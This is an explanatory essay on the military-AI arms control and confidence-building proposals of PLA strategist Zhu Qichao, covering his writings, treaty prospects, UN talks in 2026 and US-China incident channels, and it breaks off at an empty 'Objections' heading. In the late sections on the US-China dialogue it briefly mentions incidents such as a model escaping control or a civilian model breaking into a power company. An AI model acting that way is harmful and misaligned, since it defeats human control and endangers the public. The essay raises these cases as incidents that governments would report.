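# Zhu Qichao on arms control and confidence-building for military AI

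## Who Zhu Qichao is and the ideas the proposals rest on

Zhu Qichao is a Chinese defence-technology strategist at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. He writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) is changing war, and since at least 2017 has argued that states should agree on rules for its military use and discuss its dangers with each other. Military AI ranges from software that sorts intelligence for a commander to weapons that find and attack targets without needing an order. Diplomats have debated such weapons since the 2010s under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. Most of Zhu's contributions to the debate are a few sentences at the end of an article on a broader subject, so understanding them depends heavily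 on knowing who wrote them and what a few technical terms mean.

### Posts at a military university

These details of Zhu's career come from author notes that newspapers and journals printed with four articles. The note to Zhu (2017), *AI and the next revolution in military defense*, in the state-run English-language newspaper China Daily, lists Zhu as director and professor of the university's Center for National Security and Strategic Studies. The note to Zhu and Long (2019), *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will transform future war"), lists Zhu as head of an institute for national security and military strategy, which may be the same body under another name, and as a research fellow at the university's think tank on defence-technology strategy. The note to Zhu and Wang (2023), *军用人工智能国际安全治理亟待加强* ("International security governance of military AI urgently needs strengthening"),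 lists Zhu as the think tank's deputy director, and the note to Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security*, from 2025, as its director. None of them gives a military rank.

The university exists to make the Chinese military technologically stronger. Jiang Chenglong (2026), in *Military official emphasizes innovation, self-reliance*, calls it one of China's top military universities and reports that its political commissar, the Communist Party's representative in its leadership, called for breakthroughs that would end China's dependence on others for core technology. Zhu shares that goal and wants China to be ahead, even while proposing restraint. In the 2025 article, Zhu calls for an "independent and controllable" Chinese AI industry with its own chips and algorithms.

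Zhu does not formally speak for the Chinese government, which sets out its positions in its own documents. These include two position papers on AI that its disarmament ambassador submitted to the United Nations in 2021 and 2022. The government also issued a white paper on arms control in November 2025, which was the first to give a chapter to outer space, cyberspace and AI, according to Tianjiao Jiang (2026) in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*. Su and Yuan (2023), two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, separate official papers from experts' writings in their survey *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. They count people at PLA institutes as experts, which puts Zhu in that group.

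That does not make Zhu independent. The articles appeared in state and party outlets, none of them criticises a Chinese policy on military AI, and the 2025 one opens with a Party plenum and a quotation from Xi Jinping. Zhu's agreement with the official line is therefore weak evidence of Zhu's private views. The articles are more informative where the official papers are vague. Su and Yuan found no detailed measures in the 2021 position paper, so even a brief suggestion from a senior PLA researcher, such as one for trust measures among China, the United States and Russia, may add something. The article doesn't show whether anyone in government had asked for the suggestion or liked it.

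### The texts, and whose views they hold

Five publications carry most of what Zhu has put into print on the subject.

| Year | Authors | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Zhu | Article in China Daily | Dangers of AI in war; a call for talks among think tanks and for an international law on AI weapons |
| 2019 | Zhu, Wang Shu and Long Kun | Chinese translation of Paul Scharre's *Army of None* | Autonomous weapons: their history, ethics, legality and control |
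| 2019 | Zhu and Long | Review of the same book in China International Strategy Review | Summary of Scharre's argument, with praise and some objections |
| 2023 | Zhu and Wang | Article in Global Times | Why a treaty is still far off; a call for trust measures among the large powers |
| 2025 | Zhu | Article in the journal Frontiers | How AI can serve China's national security; a short passage on international cooperation |

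Scharre, whose book takes up two of the five rows, is an American and a former Army Ranger. Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, and later moved to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea had just hosted in The Hague, prompted the 2023 article.

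Zhu spends most of the 2025 article on how AI can help with intelligence analysis, border surveillance, command decisions and the protection of infrastructure. Zhu mentions limits on the military use of AI in only half a sentence, as a matter on which China should offer its own solutions at the United Nations. Zhu is not an arms controller by profession, though someone who knew only the passages on cooperation would think so.

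The review is the longest of Zhu's own texts on weapons and the easiest to misread. Over most of its fifteen pages, Zhu and Long report what Scharre thinks, usually with phrases such as "Scharre points out". Summarizing or translating Scharre's book is not evidence that Zhu agrees with it, though translating a book of that length does suggest he thought Chinese readers should know it. The review shows Zhu's own views only where he and Long endorse a point, object to it or add something of their own.

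Scharre argues that the laws of war bind people, not machines, so people must keep control of life-and-death decisions if the laws are to keep working. The reviewers, Zhu and Long, agree and add that handing such decisions wholly to machines would let war escape legal control. They also describe at length, without taking a side, a dispute about human dignity. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that killing by algorithm violates the dignity of the person killed. Scharre answers that no law or tradition ever promised soldiers a dignified death at the enemy's hands, and that the complaint is really about war. The reviewers list Scharre's four options for limiting autonomous weapons and remark only that he should have developed them further, which does not commit Zhu to any of the four.

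The objections come on the last two pages and are clearly the reviewers' own. Scharre predicts that autonomous weapons will at first strengthen the great military powers and later favour weaker states, but he does not explain how, and Zhu and Long want an explanation. They also object to what they see as American bias, such as calling Syria and Iraq "rogue states" and describing China as a surveillance state in the making.

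Even these passages may not fully reflect Zhu's own opinions, because Zhu wrote them with Long. Long was a master's student and an intern at the think tank in 2019, and Zhu was the senior of the two and is listed first, but nothing in the review shows who wrote what. The same uncertainty applies to the 2023 article, whose second author was Wang, an assistant research fellow. The two articles Zhu wrote alone are better evidence of Zhu's opinions, although the English text of the 2025 article is an unofficial translation, so its exact wording is the translator's.

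### People and the decision loop

Zhu takes his vocabulary for human control from Scharre, whose scheme he and Long endorse as concise and clear. The scheme starts from the American fighter pilot John Boyd's theory of combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the loop faster and more accurately tends to win, which is the main military reason for having machines do more of it.

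With a human *in* the loop, the machine does part of the task, then waits for a person to tell it to go on. The review's example is the precision-guided weapon, which steers itself to a target that a person has picked. With a human *on* the loop, the machine can do the whole task by itself while a person watches and can step in. Aegis, the American system that defends ships against missiles and aircraft, can work this way. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody steps in after launch. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, searches an area for enemy radars and attacks the ones it finds.

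The meaning of "autonomous weapon" varies even within the review. Scharre defines it as a weapon that completes the whole cycle of searching for a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A few lines later the reviewers divide autonomous weapons into semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous ones, which would include guided missiles, although Scharre's definition excludes them. The narrower sense is the useful one. It covers weapons that can search for, choose and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated them. The choice matters because a ban on autonomous weapons in the wide sense would cover a large part of every modern arsenal.

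Human control, the usual remedy in this literature, requires that people keep the ability to judge, authorise and stop a use of force. Zhu was already using the term "in the loop" in 2017, arguing that when some systems have a person in the loop and others do not, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for a disaster. Zhu named the pilot, the programmer, the procurement officer and the commander as possibilities.

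Test and evaluation means checking, before and during service, that a military system works reliably and within its intended limits, for instance by trying out a target-recognition program on decoys. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems used to detect a nuclear attack and to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons, including early-warning radars and the officers who read their screens.

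### First strikes and crises

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers have little reason to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Strategists developed the idea in the twentieth century for nuclear weapons. Zhu and Long follow Scharre in dividing it into two parts.

First-strike stability holds when neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate, and each fears retaliation too much to attack. Two countries that both keep nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea are in roughly this position. Crisis stability concerns whether leaders can still slow down or call off a confrontation once it has begun. The review's example of failure is the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because news of the peace agreement had not yet reached them.

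The distinction is useful because the same weapon can improve the first kind of stability and damage the second. A fully autonomous weapon needs no radio link to its operators, so an enemy gains less by knocking out communications satellites at the start of a war and is less tempted to strike first. But the weapon is also dangerous in a crisis, because nobody can recall it without a link and its speed leaves leaders less time to think.

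It is harder to tell whether other effects would strengthen or weaken stability. Some scholars expect swarms of drones to favour the attacker and so make first strikes more tempting; Scharre replies that the defender can have swarms too. Scharre also considers what the reviewers call the "mad robot theory", on which leaders grow more careful because nobody can predict what the machines will do. The opposing worry is that a machine cannot grasp what a leader intends or when to back down. The reviewers conclude that nobody can yet say whether autonomous weapons will strengthen or weaken stability overall. This leaves Zhu free to favour precautions without claiming that every such weapon makes war more likely.

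### Limits, trust and unofficial talks

Arms control means limits that states agree to place on developing, holding or using a kind of weapon, whether or not the agreement is legally binding. The treaty that bans states from making or keeping chemical weapons is a clear example. Zhu and Wang use the agreements on chemical and biological weapons as the standard for judging what military AI still lacks.

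A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, doesn't limit weapons but lowers the risk that one side will misread the other. Shared definitions can serve the same purpose. If a Chinese and an American officer both say that a system is under human control, it helps to know that they mean the same thing. In its glossary of military AI terms, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS, 2024) explains "autonomous weapons" and holds that people should keep the ability to intervene as weapons become more autonomous.

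Much of this work goes on in Track II dialogues, unofficial talks between experts from different countries that often prepare ideas for governments. These experts can propose ideas that no diplomat could raise without seeming to concede something, but they cannot commit anyone to them. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, as Sisson records in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In May 2026 the Chinese and American heads of state agreed to open a separate intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026).

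Zhu and Wang praise the Chinese institutes that organise such meetings but do not say whether either of them has taken part. Zhu proposed similar talks in 2017, more than two years before the Brookings and Tsinghua experts first met. He called for a "double-track security dialogue", organised by think tanks, to exchange information and look for ways to prevent wars that begin through miscalculation. It is unclear from the article whether "double-track" simply translates "Track II" or means that officials should talk alongside the experts.

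## Whether a treaty limiting military AI is possible

In 2017 Zhu called for an international law on AI weapons. In February 2023 Zhu and Wang said in Global Times that an agreement comparable to those on chemical and biological weapons was still a long way off. The REAIM summit in The Hague had just ended with a "call to action" for governments, companies and think tanks to work together on the unintended consequences of military AI and on who is responsible for them.

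### The argument of the 2023 article

Zhu and Wang take it as given that armed forces will use AI, because they believe disruptive technologies have often been used first in war. The remaining question is what rules should govern its use. They credit the Hague document with strengthening existing agreement, but they call it mild and note that it is not binding. Only about 60 of the more than 80 countries represented signed it, and Israel, a strong AI power, did not. They conclude that a treaty is far off, presumably because states that would not all sign even this document are unlikely to accept limits on their weapons.

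They see three obstacles. One is disagreement over lethal autonomous weapons. Most developing countries, represented by the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Union, want a binding agreement to restrict or ban them. Some developed countries, led by the European Union, stress that AI has both civilian and military uses and would settle for a political declaration. The United States and Russia obstruct any control, and the Americans argue that military AI makes war more humane.

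Another obstacle is rivalry among the great powers, which Zhu and Wang consider the worst since the Cold War. It has shut some states out of the discussion. The organisers did not invite Russia to The Hague because of the war in Ukraine, so Russia could not sign. Zhu and Wang also accuse the United States of putting up technology barriers in fields such as chips and 5G to protect its hegemony. They argue that all countries need to work together on the risks of AI because it is hard to explain and may develop in unexpected ways, and that the barriers hinder this work.

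The premise about inevitability is true of military AI in general, but we can infer little from it about any particular weapon. In their May 2023 article *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and consider a ban on all its military uses unworkable. But they also point out that states restricted poison gas and exploding bullets even though they could never have given up industrial chemistry, and banned lasers designed to blind people before armies came to depend on them.

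The Hague call's vagueness is a better reason to doubt it than its non-binding status, which matters less than Zhu and Wang suggest. Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether it works. Armies used gas in the First World War despite a treaty, while an informal arrangement to limit missile exports has had some success. States hold back mostly because they fear that an enemy will answer in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

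Rivalry doesn't rule out a treaty, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed many. Lamberth and Scharre think the Cold War made arms control easier, because only two governments had to agree before others followed. AI has spread much more widely, so more countries would have to take part.

The complaint about technology barriers is the weakest of the three. Export controls may well slow joint research on safety, but Zhu and Wang do not explain how they stop states from agreeing on a limit. Washington and Moscow concluded their treaties while Western governments were restricting sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. Lamberth and Scharre even want the United States to keep its control over chip-making and hold back China's production of advanced chips as groundwork for arms control, because chips are physical and governments can track and withhold them. A Chinese reader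 could fairly reply that one side denying chips to the other is not an agreement between them.

### Chemical weapons and autonomous weapons

In their 2019 review, Zhu and Long report, without objecting, Scharre's more general account of why arms control succeeds or fails. Scharre examined the main historical cases and found that three things mattered: how terrible states think a weapon's effects are, how useful they think it is in war, and whether the parties cooperate. In this account, efforts to control autonomous weapons have gone slowly for reasons of definition, technology and politics. States do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Nobody knows yet how armies will use such weapons or how the weapons will affect war. And each state wants to get the most it can out of a new field.

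Chemical weapons, which Zhu and Wang chose as their standard, do well on the test of horror. According to Lamberth and Scharre, ancient prohibitions on poison prepared the way for modern bans on gas. But autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury, since a bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or a program chose the target. Zhu and Long note that the legal rule against unnecessary suffering hardly applies to autonomous weapons, because the rule concerns the injury a weapon causes and the dispute is about how the decision to attack is made.

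Military value probably matters more than how horrible a weapon is. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, yet states have renounced gas and kept nuclear weapons. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the much greater usefulness of nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons also promise much more military value than gas. Zhu and Long list savings in personnel (a single American Predator drone needs dozens of people to fly it and analyse its data), reactions faster than any human's, and the ability to keep fighting when the enemy jams communications.

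Scharre observed that great military powers led most of the successful weapons bans of the past. Campaign groups have led the effort to ban autonomous weapons, and Scharre found no major military power among the states supporting those groups.

A ban on autonomy would also be harder to define than the simple rule "no gas", and harder to check. Even the gas ban in force before the First World War had a loophole. It covered only gas released from projectiles, so it technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. Inspectors can look for stocks of chemicals, but an autonomous weapon may look exactly like an ordinary one, and its owner can change the software after they leave. Lamberth and Scharre consider devices that would report every software change, but warn that an innocent update just before a conflict might then look like cheating.

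The comparison with chemical weapons supports Zhu and Wang's pessimism on nearly every point, but it also makes the 2023 Hague call look less disappointing than they suggest. States first restricted gas in 1899, banned its use in 1925 (with Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserving the right to retaliate in kind) and agreed to give up the weapons themselves only in 1993. The Hague call is mild, but that is about what one would expect if it is compared with the first of those steps.

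### Scharre's four options

Scharre proposes four ways to limit autonomous weapons. States could ban fully autonomous ones, ban those that target people, draw up rules for how autonomous weapons behave, or adopt a general principle on the role of human judgement in war. Zhu and Long complain that Scharre merely lists the options. That is a little harsh, since Scharre spends about seven pages on them, according to their footnote, and Zhu and Long don't develop any of the four.

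The later article by Lamberth and Scharre helps clarify which of these limits could work. A ban on full autonomy would be hard to verify because autonomy depends on software, which outsiders can't easily inspect. A ban on weapons that target people might be easier to verify if states prohibited all small armed drones, with or without AI, because outsiders can see a drone's size and payload. Rules of behaviour would suit unmanned warships because anyone can observe how they act near other vessels, although a software update could change that behaviour. States could sign a general principle most easily, but compliance with it would be the hardest to check.

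Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, now supports the ban on targeting people. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that he also wants to prohibit systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

Zhu and Long's objection to the term "rogue states" also matters for arms control, because Scharre uses the term when he predicts that the most brutal regimes would ignore an agreement. The label is loaded, but the worry behind it has some basis. Syria, one of Scharre's examples, joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, and the treaty organisation's investigators later found that Syrian forces had kept using such weapons. Zhu and Long do not suggest how an agreement should deal with a government that cheats. So far cheating has not been the main difficulty with autonomous weapons, because states have not agreed on any rules that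 a government could break.

### Where China stands

Zhu and Wang sort the developing countries, the Europeans, the Americans and the Russians by what each wants done about autonomous weapons, but they put China in none of these camps. They present China as a contributor: it signed the Hague call, its think tanks organise dialogues, and its position papers of 2021 and 2022 promote principles such as "ethics first" and "people-centred" AI. They do not make clear whether Beijing wants a ban.

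Su and Yuan report that China insists on human control of weapons in both position papers and, in the 2021 paper, opposes using AI to undermine its sovereignty and territorial security. But China does not define the "responsible" development it calls for. Under a Chinese working paper from July 2022, weapons with "a high degree of autonomy" would be acceptable so long as people always control them. Su and Yuan infer that China is unlikely to propose any rule restricting the development of military AI, given how fast it is adding AI to its own forces. No Chinese official has told them this. They wrote for the European Leadership Network, a research group, in a project funded by an arms control bureau with the same name as the US State Department's.

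Zhu and Wang's complaint about technology barriers is best read as the government's position, and their summary also shows where it comes from. The 2021 paper objects to "man-made barriers", and the 2022 paper to "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology. Zhu and Wang use nearly the same phrases about the United States.

China's later conduct at the REAIM summits makes the omission more serious. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China declined. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States did. Zhu and Wang could not have known this in 2023, but they counted Israel's missing signature as evidence that a treaty was far off, and by the same reasoning China's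 missing signatures are evidence too. In the 2025 article, Zhu does not mention China's refusal in Seoul.

The November 2025 white paper leaves unclear whether China would accept limits. Jiang expects China to be more active on arms control for new technologies, but says Beijing sees the danger in the unilateralism of certain countries, not in the technologies themselves. A government with this view has less reason to limit the technology. Jiang mentions four explicit objections to the weaponisation of space but nothing as specific on AI weapons, which fits Su and Yuan's judgement.

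### The forecast and the talks of 2026

Zhu and Wang were right that no treaty was near, but negotiators made some progress, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for using that draft as a basis for negotiations grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This reduced the problem of definition, which Scharre had counted among the main causes of delay.

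The text was weaker than most delegations had wanted. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reported to have weakened safety provisions in UN talks on AI weapons"), relays a Washington Post investigation. American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed behind closed doors on the last day. These included requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that a person review targets picked by AI before an attack. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Tan, who writes for China's state news agency, does not say what the Chinese delegation did.

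The United States and Russia worked together here despite their rivalry, which counts against the idea that rivalry prevents a treaty. The East Asia Institute in South Korea, quoted by Phoenix News (凤凰网, 2026), attributes their cooperation to the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI, Russia's distrust of Western-led rules, and both countries' status as nuclear powers with permanent seats on the Security Council. Russia had a full seat in Geneva and still said no, so its exclusion from The Hague also looks less important now.

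In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on whether to move to negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. China did not, but it may have abstained rather than voted in favour.

The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The campaign puts worldwide support at 130 countries, with about a dozen opposed. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes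 how the majority gave up one phrase after another during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three the draft contained neither.

States eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, while CNA's report under the same headline (2026) stresses that the agreement does not settle whether the regulations will be binding.

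Of the obstacles in the 2023 article, disagreement over the weapons themselves best explains this outcome. Zhu and Wang correctly named the two governments that would resist most, but they did not mention the consensus rule, which allowed a dozen opponents to hold up 130 supporters. Their description of Europe is also out of date. Belgium, an EU member, warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the convention.

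Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, is also pessimistic about a global agreement. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Geiss told an audience at Tsinghua University in mid-2026 that a convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current climate. Geiss suggested that the United States and China discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. At the same event Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said the two countries should lead the rule-making, which fits Scharre's account of past bans. Zhu and Wang similarly end by calling for measures to build trust among China, the United States and Russia.

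Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one among themselves outside the convention, as other governments did with landmines in 1997. Løvold thinks they will now have to. Zhu and Wang's argument does not rule this out, because their standard is a treaty that nearly every state joins. The landmine treaty has led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably begin without at least the United States and Russia.

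## Trust measures between China, the United States and other powers

Zhu responds to the lack of a treaty in one sentence in 2023 and a short passage in 2025. At the end of their article, Zhu and Wang ask China, the United States, Russia and other large powers to talk more and explore "relevant trust measures". They hope to keep the misuse of military AI from escalating a conflict or causing a humanitarian disaster, but they name no measures. Trust measures are better suited to preventing escalation than humanitarian disasters. A phone call may keep a clash between two navies from spreading, but it does little for civilians whom a faulty targeting program has selected.

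### Tiers and buffer zones

By 2025 Zhu had more suggestions, though they were now about AI security in general. Zhu recommended that China use consultations at the United Nations to offer its own solutions on the control of military AI. Zhu also recommended that China set up "a tiered and classified trust system for technical cooperation" and build "buffer zones" for managing risk through its dialogues with the United States and the European Union. The last suggestion was to deepen technical cooperation on security through BRICS (named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security body in which China and Russia are the leading members.

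The tiers could sort partners or technologies, but partners fit the wording better. The rest of the sentence proposes talks to manage risk with the United States and Europe, and cooperation with BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. If the tiers sort technologies instead, China might share methods for testing civilian models, discuss military software only in outline and withhold data on its weapons. Zhu recommends something similar at home, where the state would supervise AI in grades and keep a "negative list" for core areas of national security.

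Russia's role also changes between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 it was described as one of three powers that needed to build trust with each other. In the 2025 passage, Zhu does not name Russia, and includes it only as a member of the two groups with which China would cooperate. India also belongs to both groups, yet Indian and Chinese troops fought on their Himalayan border in 2020, so membership is a poor guide to which armies might misread each other.

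Zhu says that dialogue would build the buffer zones, so he more likely means standing contacts than a strip of land that keeps two armies apart. These contacts would give officials time to ask what happened before commanders react. Navies could also set up physical zones by agreeing on stretches of sea where neither sends autonomous vessels.

The proposal on the United Nations adds the least. China already takes part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and Zhu does not suggest another forum or say what China should propose there.

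Zhu leaves out most of what a negotiator would need. He doesn't say whether soldiers, diplomats or trade officials would conduct the talks, what they would tell each other in advance, or what a government should do when the other side breaks a promise. He also doesn't say whether the PLA would disclose anything about its own systems.

### Why such measures might work without a treaty

Negotiators spent years disagreeing over what an autonomous weapon is, and inspectors cannot easily check software. A hotline avoids both problems, and so does a rule that vessels keep a certain distance apart, which applies whether a person or a program is steering. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report by Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz, favours such rules because anyone can watch how a drone behaves, a reason Scharre also gave later with Lamberth.

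The precedents are Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union that did not reduce either side's missiles or ships. The two countries agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1972, after five years of negotiation, they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their navies and set up regular consultations.

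CNAS offers a list of possible measures for military AI, for discussion and without endorsing any of them. Apart from those on testing and nuclear weapons, they are:

| Measure | What states would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public norms | Announce principles for responsible use | They ring hollow if the state acts otherwise |
| Track II dialogue | Let unofficial experts explore ideas | It commits nobody |
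| Military-to-military dialogue | Have officers explain how deployed systems behave | It is hardest to hold when trust is lowest |
| Code of conduct | Agree on written principles, binding or not | A state that holds back is exposed if others cheat |
| Shared civilian research | Work together on making AI safe | The results may improve a rival's weapons |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Set rules of behaviour, give notice of deployments, open a hotline | Some states may gain by breaking the rules |
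| Marking | Show a system's degree of autonomy with paint, lights or radio signals | Others may misread the signal, or it may be false |
| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems out of agreed places | Agreeing may look like giving up a territorial claim |

Some of these measures bring back the problem of definition. Marking requires states to agree on degrees of autonomy, and advance notice requires them to agree on which deployments count. For advance notice, negotiators could avoid the dispute by writing "uncrewed" instead of "autonomous", since it is much easier to establish whether a boat has people aboard than what its software can decide.

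The later record is mixed. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. Chinese and Indian troops fought despite several border agreements. In 2020, however, both sides mostly avoided firearms, as agreements from 1996 and 2005 required, and CNAS thinks this probably kept the death toll down.

Zhou Bo, the Chinese senior colonel who later called for China and the United States to lead on rules, proposed trust measures for military AI in February 2020, three years before Zhu and Wang did. His proposal was more specific than theirs, and he gave the Incidents at Sea Agreement as the model.

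### An invented collision

The following case is hypothetical, since neither Zhu nor CNAS works through one. A Chinese and an American uncrewed patrol boat collide at night near a reef that China and the Philippines both claim, and the American boat sinks. Both boats had already lost their radio links, and nobody ashore saw the collision. The Americans do not know whether a Chinese commander ordered a ramming or a navigation program failed. Each navy sends a warship to recover the wreckage and mistakes the other's warship for the next step in an attack.

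Suppose first that, a week earlier, each navy had told the other that it would have uncrewed boats in the area. They might then have kept the boats apart. If the boats had still collided, both headquarters would at least know at once whose they were and that no sailors had died, though not whether the collision was deliberate. But a navy that is spying will not want to announce it, and a government that claims the reef may feel that giving notice amounts to asking permission.

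A hotline would help after a collision. A Chinese officer could call within minutes to say that nobody had ordered the collision and that the approaching ship would only tow the damaged boat away. The officer could be lying, but the Americans could check the statement against what the ship did next.

A hotline is useless if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, the month Zhu and Wang published their article, American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course, while Washington said it was a spy balloon. The American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but the Chinese side declined. People propose hotlines for incidents like this, in which governments dispute the purpose of an uncrewed craft.

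Rules of behaviour would change the most, because they work before anyone has to call. Suppose both navies had agreed to keep uncrewed boats 500 metres from each other's vessels and to let them fire only if fired upon. Programmers could write both rules into the software, making the collision less likely. If it happened anyway, radar tracks might show which boat had broken the distance rule, without anyone inspecting its code. The tracks could not show whether the breach was deliberate, but repeated breaches by the same boat would be harder to explain as accidents.

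### Unofficial talks

Brookings and Tsinghua University's CISS have discussed some of these questions since 2019. R. David Edelman's *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) draws on his seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. It discusses the prospects for new government talks and shared worries about AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. Track II talks may gain influence later if some participants move into government.

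It is not clear whether Zhu has ever taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. Zhu and Wang say that CISS and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association organise regular exchanges with think tanks from the United States, the European Union, India, Indonesia and Malaysia, among others. They do not list Russia, although it is one of the three powers that they want to build trust.

CISS experts have also been more concrete than Zhu. In May 2026, CISS deputy director Xiao Qian warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from that month, lists Xiao's suggestions: technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, talks about terminology, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Xiao considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic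 and preferred narrow subjects on which both countries clearly shared a risk.

### The government dialogue of 2026

Chinese and American officials held a first dialogue on AI in May 2024, then did not formally discuss its risks for two years. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed to resume talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while the Chinese announcement gave no details. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators were now coordinating the subject because they meet more often than other officials. The talks would therefore probably lean towards export controls and the governance of models. The Chinese commerce ministry later confirmed that the first round took place in September as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*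 (2026).

Under the agreement that came out of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents, similar to a hotline, and hold another round of talks in November. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not define an incident or mention armed forces. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, describes the original proposal as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. Such incidents could include a runaway weapon or a civilian model that breaks into a power company.

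Chinese commentary suggests that the dialogue will focus on civilian models. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected three topics, none of them military: how to grade risks, how to report incidents such as a model escaping control, and how to bring in more countries. But it raised practical questions that Zhu leaves out, such as which events a government must report, how soon, and what happens if it doesn't.

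Bessent said in November that the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings and that the channel would carry prompt warnings of serious incidents, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next round as planned for that month.

In a separate, military part of the September agreement, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though the Chinese statement gave little detail. For the two patrol boats, this memorandum may well matter more than the AI channel, because a naval officer would want to reach another naval officer, and trade officials are unlikely to know where the boats were.

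Trump and Xi discussed AI in war when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is broader and vaguer. It reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Beijing has not confirmed Bessent's version, so the agreement is known only from the U.S. side.

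On the same day, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin held the first meeting between the leaders of all three countries, the combination Zhu and Wang had asked for. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) reports that Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms to reduce misjudgement, while Putin offered cooperation on governing AI. But the topics it lists from the joint declaration include nuclear risk and energy, not AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the promised dialogue on nuclear risks has no timetable, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. There is no sign that Zhu's article influenced any of this. The summit shows that the three governments can meet on such matters, which was far from obvious in early 2023.

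### Objections

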